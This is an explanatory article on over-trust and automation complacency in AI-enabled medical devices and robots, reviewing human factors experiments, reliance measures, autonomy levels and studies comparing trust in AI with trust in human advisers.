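# Over-trust in AI-enabled medical devices and robots

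## What is over-trust in a device?

Over-trust in a medical device means trusting it to do more than it can in the case at hand. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined the problem since the 1980s, at first mostly in aircraft and industrial plants. It now matters in medicine because of AI-enabled devices. These are medical devices and robots whose output or action depends on a machine-learning model, a program that learned from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

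Suppose an emergency physician reads wrist radiographs with software that labels each film "normal" or "fracture". The software has been right all week. On Monday the physician traced the outline of every bone before looking at the label, but by Friday the physician only glances at each film. That evening, a film shows a thin fracture through the scaphoid, a small bone near the base of the thumb. The software labels it "normal", the physician signs it off, and the patient goes home without a splint.

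*Trust* is the physician's expectation that the label would be right, and *reliance* is signing the film because of it. The expectation was higher than the software's performance on this film justified, so it was over-trust, and acting on it was *over-reliance*. The decline in the physician's inspection between Monday and Friday is *automation complacency*, which means monitoring an automated system less than its failures require. Letting the label replace one's own search of the film is *automation bias*. The opposite of over-trust is *under-trust*, as when the same physician, after a run of false alarms, might dismiss a correct "fracture" label.

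Signing the film was also a *use error*, a user's action (or failure to act) that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend and the user did not expect. The term does not imply that the user is to blame. *Human factors engineering* is the practice of preventing such errors by designing and testing a device around what its users perceive, understand and do.

### Trust and reliance

Most of this research starts from the definition of trust in Lee and See (2004). *Trust in Automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is not involved if nothing the person cares about depends on the machine. Lee and See place trust in a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances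 allow. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, other factors can prevent one from leading to the other. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

Trust and reliance can each be wrong without the other. A physician who knows that the software is poor at scaphoid fractures may still accept its label because forty people are waiting. The physician's trust is accurate, but the reliance is misplaced. A colleague may believe that the software never errs but work in a department where everyone must record their own reading before the label appears, so the excess trust does no damage. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) makes a similar distinction between appraisal errors, in which the operator misjudges which option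 is better, and action errors, in which the operator knows which is better and picks the other one. Better information about the device's accuracy might cure an appraisal error, but it would do little for the physician with the full waiting room, who already knows the software's weakness.

A questionnaire about trust is weak evidence of how someone will behave with a device. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%, the reverse of what the scale's name suggests.

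*Trust calibration* is the match between a person's trust and the device's reliability. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the device's capability and distrust when it falls short. They also describe the specificity of trust, which matters a great deal in medicine. Trust has high functional specificity if it reflects the capability of each of a system's functions, and high temporal specificity if it changes as capability changes from moment to moment and from one situation to the next. If the wrist software is right on 97 films in 100 but finds only six in ten scaphoid fractures, a physician who expects it to be right 97% of the time has calibrated trust overall but over-trusts it when checking for scaphoid fractures.

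An older vocabulary describes what people do with automation without mentioning attitudes at all. Parasuraman and Riley, writing in 1997, distinguished four things:

- *Use* is the operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation.
- *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions.
- *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, and false alarms commonly cause it.
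- *Abuse* is the work of designers and managers, who automate a function without due regard for what this does to the people left operating it.

What looks like an individual clinician's carelessness may result from abuse. If a hospital installs the wrist software and halves the time allowed per film, the misuse that follows stems from a management decision. Parasuraman and Riley noted that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

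Lee later came to think that calibration is too narrow a frame. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argued that research aimed at calibrating trust neglects the relational side of working with increasingly capable automation. That may well be right for a robot that shares a task with a surgical team over several hours, but for a label on a radiograph, calibration still covers most of what can go wrong.

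### Four outcomes

If the device is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts or rejects its output, there are four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses the names below, and the examples come from the wrist clinic.

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Device right** | Correct adherence: a true "fracture" label leads to a splint | Detrimental overriding: the physician dismisses a true "fracture" label (under-reliance, where under-trust shows) |
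| **Device wrong** | Detrimental adherence: the physician signs off a false "normal" (over-reliance, where over-trust shows) | Corrective overriding: the physician finds the fracture despite the "normal" label |

Over-trust can also occur when the device is right. If the physician barely looked at Wednesday's films and the labels happened to be correct, the record for Wednesday shows only correct adherence.

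How often a person and a device together reach the right answer does not show whether the person over-trusts the device. That accuracy can rise because users get better at telling good output from bad, or simply because they accept more of everything from a device that is usually right. Mishra and colleagues separated these two effects in an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. They chose the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, which meant that agreement carried no information about correctness. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Pricing used cars is very different from reading radiographs, but accuracy has the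 same limitation as a measure of trust in both.

Another difficulty is that the table leaves out what the user would have decided alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers disagree about how to account for this. Under the older convention, anyone who ends up with the device's wrong answer has over-relied on it. Under the stricter convention, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows, users have over-relied only if they were right at first, saw wrong advice and switched. A physician who had already missed the scaphoid fracture before the "normal" label appeared would therefore be over-reliant under the older convention but not the stricter one, because the label didn't change the decision. The stricter convention seems closer to what most people mean by relying on something, but it requires someone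 to record the user's opinion before the output appears. Most of the 22 experiments did so, but 20 of them used lay participants, and no such record exists in a clinic where the label and film arrive together.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, built the same point into a formal definition. Their reliance level is

γ = Pr(final choice = device's recommendation | device's recommendation ≠ person's own)

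which leaves out every case where person and device agree, because in those cases nobody can tell whose judgement the person followed. They then imagine a rational decision-maker who sees both recommendations and the case itself, and who picks whichever recommendation has the better expected result. Over-reliance means having a higher γ than this decision-maker, and under-reliance a lower one.

The definition separates two kinds of loss that ordinary scoring combines. Suppose a physician and the software disagree on ten films, the software is right on seven, and the films contain enough evidence to tell which seven. The ideal reader sides with the software on those seven. A real reader also sides with it seven times, but on five films where it is right and two where it is wrong, and so rejects two correct labels. This reader's γ is 0.7, the ideal level, so Guo and colleagues would attribute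 the whole shortfall to poor discrimination between cases. Telling the reader to trust the software less would not help, because the overall level of trust is already calibrated and the problem is the poor match between trust and individual cases.

### Commission and omission errors

Over-reliance produces two kinds of error. One is the *commission error*, which means following wrong output. For example, a physician might start treatment for a heart attack because software misread an electrocardiogram (the tracing of the heart's electrical activity), or a surgeon might cut along the tumour margin drawn on a surgical robot's display after the tissue underneath has shifted.

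An *omission error* means failing to act because the device gave no warning. For example, a nurse might fail to check on a deteriorating patient because the monitor has stayed quiet. In robotic surgery, a surgeon might carry on while an instrument outside the camera's view presses on the bowel, because the robot has signalled no collision. Lee and See cite a case from shipping in which the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

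Whether an error counts as commission or omission depends partly on the interface. In the wrist clinic, the software printed the word "normal", so the physician followed wrong output and made an error of commission. If the software had only drawn boxes around fractures and left other films blank, the same missed fracture would count as an omission. Comparing the two error rates across products therefore requires some care.

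### Levels of autonomy

What a user must do to catch a fault depends on the device's *level of autonomy*, meaning how much of the task it does itself. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes autonomous devices as those that perform certain tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention. It places medical devices on a spectrum from full human control to full autonomy. Most of them fit into five levels. The examples all come from Agler.

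| Level | Example | What the user must notice for a fault to be caught |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Software that interprets electrocardiograms | The tracing does not support the interpretation |
| Alert | GI Genius, which helps detect possible signs of colon cancer | A suspicious area that the software has not flagged, or a flag on harmless tissue |
| Navigation display | Caption Guidance, which guides a user through a heart ultrasound | The guidance does not fit the patient's anatomy or the image obtained |
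| Closed-loop therapy | Insulin pump that adjusts its own delivery | The patient's condition does not fit the sensor reading or the dose |
| Autonomous action | Maestro, a surgical system that moves the camera to keep a chosen instrument centred | The movement is wrong for this moment, early enough to stop it |

When a device gives advice, the user usually has the evidence needed to check it, but checking takes attention and skill. Alerts are harder to check because their most dangerous fault is failing to sound, which leaves the user to find a problem that nothing has pointed out. Navigation displays are difficult for a different reason. The user may be seeing the patient mainly through the display, and must find a landmark that does not come from it.

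The four-outcome table fits closed-loop therapy less well, because an insulin pump makes many small adjustments that nobody accepts or rejects one by one. Relying on the pump means leaving it alone. If its glucose sensor reads too high, the pump gives too much insulin, and the screen shows a dose that matches the reading. To notice the error, the user needs information from outside the loop, such as a finger-prick test or the patient's symptoms. Agler lists loss of situational awareness among the risks of autonomy, since a user who interacts less with a device may know less about its state and the patient's.

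When a machine acts autonomously, its error may take effect before the user can interrupt it, which is another risk on Agler's list. Watching closely does not help in that case, so the decision that matters is the earlier one to switch the function on for this patient. One machine can also operate at several levels of autonomy at once. A surgical robot may follow the surgeon's hands exactly while moving its own camera, so the surgeon should not trust the camera just because they trust the arms.

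### What would show over-trust

A patient can come to harm after a clinician has used a device without anyone having over-trusted it. The device may have been right and the disease untreatable, or the fault may have been one that no user could have seen. To attribute a bad outcome to over-trust, an investigator would have to show that:

1. the device's output or action was wrong in this case, or the device missed something it was supposed to catch;
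2. the user relied on it, so that without the device the user would probably have acted differently;
3. signs of the fault were within the user's reach, with enough time and authority to act on them;
4. the user expected more of the device than its known performance in such cases justified, and did not merely follow it under time pressure or orders;
5. the reliance contributed to the harm.

Evidence for the first three points and the fifth, without the fourth, would establish over-reliance and leave its cause open.

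Hindsight is most misleading on the fourth point. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following the advice was a sound policy given what the person could know. Accepting advice that proves wrong is a failure by the first standard but may be sensible by the second, for instance if the device outperforms the user on cases of that type and nothing marked this one as unusual.

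In the wrist clinic, the hospital would have the X-ray, the software's label and the physician's signature. It would probably have no record of what the physician thought before seeing the label, or how long the physician looked at the X-ray. Physicians missed scaphoid fractures before diagnostic software existed, and one who searched the X-ray carefully but missed the fracture would leave the same record as one who never searched.

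## Why do people stop checking a machine that usually works?

In laboratory studies, researchers introduce the machine's faults themselves, so they know, as they would not in a clinic, how many there were, when each occurred and how long it stayed visible. Much of what they have learned about how checking declines goes back to a flight simulation from the early 1990s.

### The founding experiment

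*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the multitask version, participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and switched pumps to keep the fuel tanks at a set level. An imperfect computer program handled the third task, which was to watch gauges for malfunctions.

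The technical report *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the details of the study, which tested 24 adults. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges drifted off centre. When the program caught the fault, a red light came on and the program corrected it within four seconds. When the program failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers warned participants that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Participants were also told to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

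For some participants, the program caught the same share of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

Participants with the alternating program soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with the constant program continued to catch few, and the gap between the groups grew as the sessions went on. In the 1993 paper, the gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

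The constant program's reliability made no significant difference to the proportion of faults people caught. Participants who had to catch seven faults every ten minutes did no better than those who had to catch two. This suggests that people were not missing faults simply because faults were rare, though with 24 people spread over four conditions, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. Participants with the alternating program did no worse on the joystick or fuel tasks, so they don't seem to have caught more faults by neglecting their other work.

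Parasuraman and his co-authors had predicted this result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's theory that people form a fixed idea of a device when they first encounter it, and hold that idea more firmly if the device keeps behaving the same way. The idea is less likely to become fixed when a program's performance keeps changing.

In the other experiment, watching the gauges was the participants' only task, and they caught the program's failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, people watching for conflicts between aircraft likewise detected them at least as well with a computer aid as without one. People therefore stopped checking a reliable machine only when they also had something else to do.

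### The attentional model

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed and built a model around attention. Until then, researchers had mostly treated automation complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that they overlap, and that both depend on where attention goes. Their model works as a loop:

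1. The person, the situation and the machine together determine how inclined someone is to leave the machine unwatched. A favourable attitude to technology, a heavy workload and a consistently reliable machine all increase the inclination.
2. The inclination shifts attention. The person looks at the raw information less often, or looks at it but gives it less thought because the machine has already supplied an answer.
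3. What the person knows about the situation goes out of date or has gaps. Human factors researchers call this a loss of *situation awareness*.
4. If the machine is right, nothing bad happens, and the person learns that skipping the check was safe. If the machine is wrong, the person makes an omission or commission error, and discovering it weakens the inclination.

Because a good machine is right most of the time, the fourth step nearly always leads toward less checking. In the wrist clinic, each correct label between Monday and Friday gave the physician slightly more evidence that a less careful look would have been enough.

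The review found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Automation is useful because it frees attention for those other tasks. In an earlier study by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, when software took over one of the three flight tasks, people did better at some of the others, at least until practice reduced the advantage. But they also lost track of part of what the software was doing. When asked afterwards about small irregularities that the researchers had planted in the automated task, participants reported 50% of those in joystick tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management.

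Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. This may be because most practice with a machine that is usually right involves cases where checking would find no error. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second person in the room therefore does not guarantee a second check, since both people may be watching the same display.

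### The first failure

The model predicts that people will handle a machine's first failure especially badly because it follows an unbroken run of success. The 24-person experiment used a machine that failed every few minutes, but according to the paper, complacency could also limit performance if automation were 99% to 100% reliable.

A later experiment came close to those conditions. For 40 minutes, 73 people monitored three automated search feeds that made only two errors in total, one missed target and one false alarm. Only 34% of them correctly identified the miss. An average detection rate over many failures would hide this low rate, because after the first failure people know the machine can fail.

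Discovering a failure makes people more watchful, though perhaps not watchful enough. In the flight simulation, the researchers shut the program off for the last 20 minutes. Participants who had worked with the constant program began to catch more faults, but still fewer than those who had worked with the alternating one.

### Silent alarms and sounding alarms

A person can trust an alarm when it sounds without trusting its silence, or the reverse. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, use the psychologist Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance. *Compliance* is how a person responds when the alarm sounds, such as a nurse going to the bedside. *Reliance*, in a narrower sense than the one used so far, is how a person responds to silence, such as a nurse carrying on with other work because no alarm has sounded. Misplaced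 compliance leads to commission errors, and misplaced trust in silence leads to omission errors.

When designers lower an alarm's threshold, it misses fewer events but gives more false alarms. Dixon and Wickens studied the effects of both errors in two experiments in which participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems. On their account, false alarms make people slower or less willing to respond when the alarm sounds, and misses make them less willing to assume that nothing is wrong when it is silent.

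In an experiment with 32 undergraduates, an aid prone to misses affected only people's trust in its silence, but an aid prone to false alarms damaged trust in both its alarms and its silence, and hurt overall performance more. A ward monitor with many false alarms may therefore lead nurses to answer its alarms late and to keep checking patients themselves when it is silent. The extra checking would protect patients from the monitor's misses, but it would take up the time the monitor was supposed to save.

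People also find misses harder to notice than false alarms. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants monitored three automated displays and overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. One plausible reason is that a false alarm gives the user something to check, whereas a miss leaves everything looking normal. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), which reports an experiment with a drone collision aid, still described it as unclear whether misses and false alarms have different effects because of how noticeable they are or because of how they change trust.

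### More automation, worse failures

If automation draws attention away from a task, a machine that does more of the task should leave its user less prepared for a failure. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a version of this claim in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA stands for degree of automation, which resembles level of autonomy but also counts how many stages of the work the machine takes over, such as gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The *lumberjack effect*, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that routine performance improves as the degree of automation rises, but performance after a failure gets worse.

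A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). More automation tended to go with better routine performance (an average of +0.51 across 16 experiments) but worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34 across nine). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). The evidence that workload fell was weaker (−0.24, just short of statistical significance). Because the analysis used only rankings, these figures show how consistently results went one way, not how large the effects were.

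A separate analysis covered six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. There the figure for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. In medicine, this would be the difference between software that integrates a patient's symptoms into a diagnosis and software that also recommends the treatment. A user who still chooses the treatment has to think about the patient's state, which may keep the user ready to take over. The −0.90 is uncertain, however, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown.

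Most of the 18 experiments used students, which leaves open whether the lumberjack effect occurs among professionals doing realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and found no trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulation and its measures had not properly tested the prediction, and the dispute is unresolved. A null result from a single complex simulation cannot rule out the effect, but surgeons and intensive care nurses have more in common with plant operators than with students doing a computer task for an hour. Designers of medical devices should therefore test for the effect rather than assume it occurs.

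### What a check is worth

Everything so far could be read as a catalogue of human weakness. But checking takes time, and most checks of a good machine find nothing. The worth of a check depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the machine's output is wrong;
- *d*, the probability that a check catches the error if there is one;
- *L*, the loss if the error goes uncaught;
- *c*, the cost of the check, including whatever the person could have done with the time.

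A check finds and prevents an error with probability *p × d*, and each time it does so it saves *L*. Checking therefore pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check catches 80% of errors, and missing a fracture is 100 times as bad as spending the time to look carefully at the film. Checking is then worthwhile only if the software is wrong on more than 1.25% of films. A sensible physician would therefore check when the error rate is 5% and stop if it fell to 1%, even though their values hadn't changed.

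What happens to patients depends on how much checking remains. If the user checks a share *m* of all outputs, and picks them without knowing which are wrong, the share of outputs that are wrong and stay undetected is

p × (1 − m × d)

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs, again with *d* = 0.8. The numbers are illustrative, and clinicians' measured error rates vary with the device and task.

| Device's error rate | Share checked | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors undetected |
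|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| 2% | 10% | 20 | 1.6 | 18.4 |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 90% | 10 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

Suppose a hospital replaces a device that errs 5% of the time with one that errs 1% of the time, and users respond by checking 10% of its output instead of 90%. If checking catches 80% of the errors in the output checked, undetected errors fall from 14 to about 9 per 1,000 outputs. That is about a 1.5-fold improvement, even though the new device makes only a fifth as many errors. If the new device errs 2% of the time and users check 10% of its output, more errors go undetected than with the old device.

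Checking less may still be the right decision. Moving from the last row of the table to the row above saves 800 checks and lets through 6.4 more errors, so catching each of those errors would have taken 125 checks on average. Whether that is too many depends on how the error would affect the patient and what else the clinician would do with the time.

The table also shows how misleading a user's own experience can be. With the 5% device, the user catches 36 errors per 1,000 outputs, or about one in every 28. With the 1% device and little checking, the user catches fewer than one per 1,000. Unless the clinic later learns of the errors the user missed, a device that is five times better will seem 45 times better to the user. This illustrates the feedback loop in the attentional model and helps explain why the first discovered failure can come as a shock.

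In this account, over-trust means that a person's estimate of *p*, the chance that the machine is wrong, is too low for the case at hand. The wrist software described earlier is right on 97% of films but finds only six in ten scaphoid fractures. If 100 patients arrive with pain over the scaphoid and 20 of them have broken it, the software finds 12 of the fractures and labels the other eight "normal". If it raises no false alarms, it gives 88 "normal" labels, and about 9% of them are wrong. A physician who goes by the overall error rate of 3% will value checking one of these labels at about a third of its real worth.

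The person who decides whether to check may also not be the one harmed by a missed error. If a physician with a full waiting room skips a check to save a few minutes, the patient bears the harm of a missed fracture. Someone who mainly weighs the consequences for themselves will stop checking sooner than is good for the patient, even if they know accurately how often the software fails. The other quantities can also change. The value of *d* may fall if users lose the skill of reading films unaided, and *c* includes effort as well as time, because watching a machine that needs no help can be tiring. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partially automated car, people became worse at detecting hazards as the drive went on, and they reported high workload and stress.

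This account is roughly right about how the effort of checking affects people. When the gauges were the only task, looking at them took almost no effort, and people caught the failures. In the 2019 experiment with three displays, people detected fewer failures under high workload, when they had less attention to spare. The account fits less well on the error rate. It implies that people should check an unreliable machine more, yet participants in the flight simulation did no better with a program that missed seven faults per block than with one that missed two. In the 2019 experiment, detection also stayed mostly flat as reliability rose from 70% to 95%. People seem to respond more to how busy they are, and to whether the machine's behaviour changes, than to how often it is wrong. The formula is therefore more useful for judging how much checking is enough than for predicting how much people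 will do.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Some human factors researchers would drop the term "complacency". Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. They objected that it swaps one label for another without breaking the problem into measurable parts. They also thought that no observation could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, made the same complaint about Parasuraman and Manzey's model. Borrowing from John Flach, he argued that the reasoning is circular, because it blames an operator's loss of situation awareness on complacency and then uses that loss as evidence that the operator was complacent.

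This is a fair criticism of many accident reports, in which the investigator knows only that someone missed something. It is less convincing against the founding experiment, in which the researchers changed the consistency of the program, predicted which group would miss more failures, and measured the result. That prediction could have failed, and a similar one did fail in the air traffic simulation, which is evidence against the charge that nothing could refute the idea. An explanation also doesn't have to appeal to a state of mind. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer model, built from simple connected units, that reproduces the basic effect, the influence of varying reliability, and the effect of handing control back to the operator from time to time. The model answers the complaint that nobody can break complacency into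 parts, though it also suggests that researchers could manage without the word "complacency".

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more difficult objection in 2000. A person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, and even the best schedule of glances leaves gaps. Each fault in the flight simulation lasted ten seconds, so someone who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch about half of them. Missing a fault doesn't by itself show complacency, which depends on how often the person should have looked, given their other tasks. Participants had been told to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

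In the experiment, people with the alternating program faced the same tasks under the same instructions as the others, but caught far more failures without measurable harm to the rest of their work. This suggests that the others were not rationing their attention sensibly, since they gained no clear benefit from checking less. The evidence is only suggestive, because the measures of the manual tasks may have been too noisy to show a small gain.

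A better answer would compare people's monitoring with an explicit standard. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets one for a flight simulation of the same kind by assigning penalties to different ways of dividing attention. In this model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have under the model. But they became more efficient with time, and complacency should have made them less so. The result supports the claim that people under-monitor reliable machines, but it casts doubt on complacency, the usual explanation. The participants may instead have been slowly learning a difficult schedule for checking the gauges.

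Eye tracking in the 2019 experiment showed that participants looked about equally at the three displays throughout, although the displays were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. If they had simply become complacent, they would have neglected the most reliable display, and under the cost-benefit account they should have favoured the least reliable one. They seem to have trusted the displays as a set. They also overlooked many of the misses even though they kept looking at all three displays, so a person can look at a display without checking it. Parasuraman and Manzey's model allows for this because their definition of attention includes what a person does with the information after looking at it.

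Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, report that some studies found a marked increase in drivers' glances away from the road when the automation was on, but that findings across the literature are mixed. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, used eye tracking to study people monitoring with the help of AI, and argued that task results alone can hide whether users properly verify the AI's output. The wrist clinic's record for Wednesday has the same problem, because every label happened to be right that day.

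People do check a usually reliable machine less, at least when they have several things to do, but the experiments provide much less evidence about the attitude behind this. "Complacency" can describe monitoring a machine less than its failures require, provided that someone has worked out how much monitoring that is. The evidence doesn't support using the word to mean laziness or indifference.

The difference matters in court, because in hindsight there is always something a person could have noticed. Dekker describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and was therefore negligent in causing an accident that killed two people. He also imagines a lawyer reading a doctor a line from an anaesthesia journal about the importance of situation awareness, then asking about a drug reaction 18 years earlier that the doctor had not known about.

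*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) argues that the field has been wrong to treat human variability as a defect. It cites a study of anaesthetic teams whose new monitoring system, as delivered, did not let them follow rapid blood pressure changes during heart surgery. Before each operation, the staff relabelled channels and rearranged windows until they had a usable display, which they came to call the "normal" screen. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that designers install automation because it outperforms the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working. The anaesthetic teams could check their system because they had found a way to see the patient's blood pressure for themselves.

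## Do people treat AI equipment differently from other tools and advisers?

People in the flight simulations monitored a machine but had no human adviser to compare it with, so those experiments cannot show whether people relax because a source is usually right or because it is a machine. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that gives everyone the same advice and changes only its stated source.

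AI-enabled devices are partly tools and partly advisers. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) observed that ordinary instruments such as laboratory analysers give clinicians data to interpret, whereas AI systems give them an interpretation. For example, a physician with a potassium reading must still decide what is wrong with the patient, but software that labels a wrist film "normal" provides a conclusion, much as a colleague would. Most of the experiments below therefore compare AI with people, and only one set compares it with ordinary software.

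### The same advice under two names

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) is the closest test in medicine. The study recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant reviewed eight cases online, with an X-ray, a short history, and suggested findings and diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as performing on par with experts in the field. The advice was correct in six cases and wrong in two, where it included plausible findings to support the wrong diagnosis.

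Participants rated the advice on seven-point scales for agreement, usefulness, trust in the source and willingness to consult it again. Radiologists rated it about half a point higher when it was attributed to a human rather than an AI. The other physicians also rated human-attributed advice higher, by 0.22 points, but that difference could easily be chance. Radiologists rated wrong advice a full point lower than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower.

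The label had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses, but radiologists performed 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 38% better. Individuals varied widely in how they handled the two wrong suggestions.

| Response to the two wrong suggestions | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both | 28% | 17% |
| Rejected one | 44% | 41% |
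| Followed both | 28% | 42% |

The radiologists thought less of the AI's advice but followed it about as often, another case in which reliance did not match trust. A scoping review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found a similar pattern across studies. Experts trusted AI less than non-experts did, or found it less helpful, in four of five studies of attitudes, but they followed it less in only four of 11 studies of behaviour.

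The experiment is better evidence about the label's effect than about how often physicians over-rely on advice. It had no group without advice, so it can't show how many participants would have missed the diagnosis unaided. It also didn't record participants' opinions before they saw the advice, so it can't measure over-reliance in the stricter sense. The scoring was also generous, because physicians who rejected a wrong diagnosis got credit for a correct answer whatever they proposed instead.

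*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up in which 222 physicians received only correct advice, with or without a mark on the image showing the location of the problem. Without a mark, labelling the advice as coming from AI roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. With a mark, the label increased the odds by an estimated factor of about 1.2. The label had no significant effect in either specialty when the researchers analysed them separately. According to the abstract, physicians rated AI advice higher, but the difference in the results was a negligible 0.03 points. Radiologists were about a third of a point more confident in their diagnoses when they thought the advice came from AI.

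The radiologists' low opinion of AI did not reappear two years later. All the advice was correct, so accepting it more readily improved the results. The study could not detect over-reliance, which would have meant accepting wrong advice just as readily.

### Aversion and appreciation

Outside medicine, two well-known papers seem to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do. Before the paid forecasts, some saw the model's forecasts and the true results for 15 practice cases, some saw only their own forecasts and the results, some saw both, and some had no practice. They then chose to use either the model's forecasts or their own for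 all ten paid forecasts.

Human forecasters' errors were larger than the model's in every study, by 15–29% in predicting student success and by 90–97% in ranking US states by airline passengers. Even so, people who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the human, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the human make larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human. The pattern also held when the human was a stranger, so pride in one's own forecasts cannot fully explain it.

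Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference with a different measure. Participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise. The researchers calculated

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then read that the answer was 163 pounds, according either to an algorithm or to other participants. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. Someone who had first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 on the algorithm's word and to 149 on other people's. The same preference appeared in forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and of romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg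 and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the average prediction was that people would favour human advice.

The two teams studied different situations. Participants in the 2019 experiments were not shown a record of the algorithm's errors. In the 2015 studies, people chose the model less often after seeing it err, but as Logg and colleagues pointed out, those who had seen no forecasts at all chose it more often than the human. It is therefore a misreading to cite the earlier paper as proof that people generally dislike algorithms.

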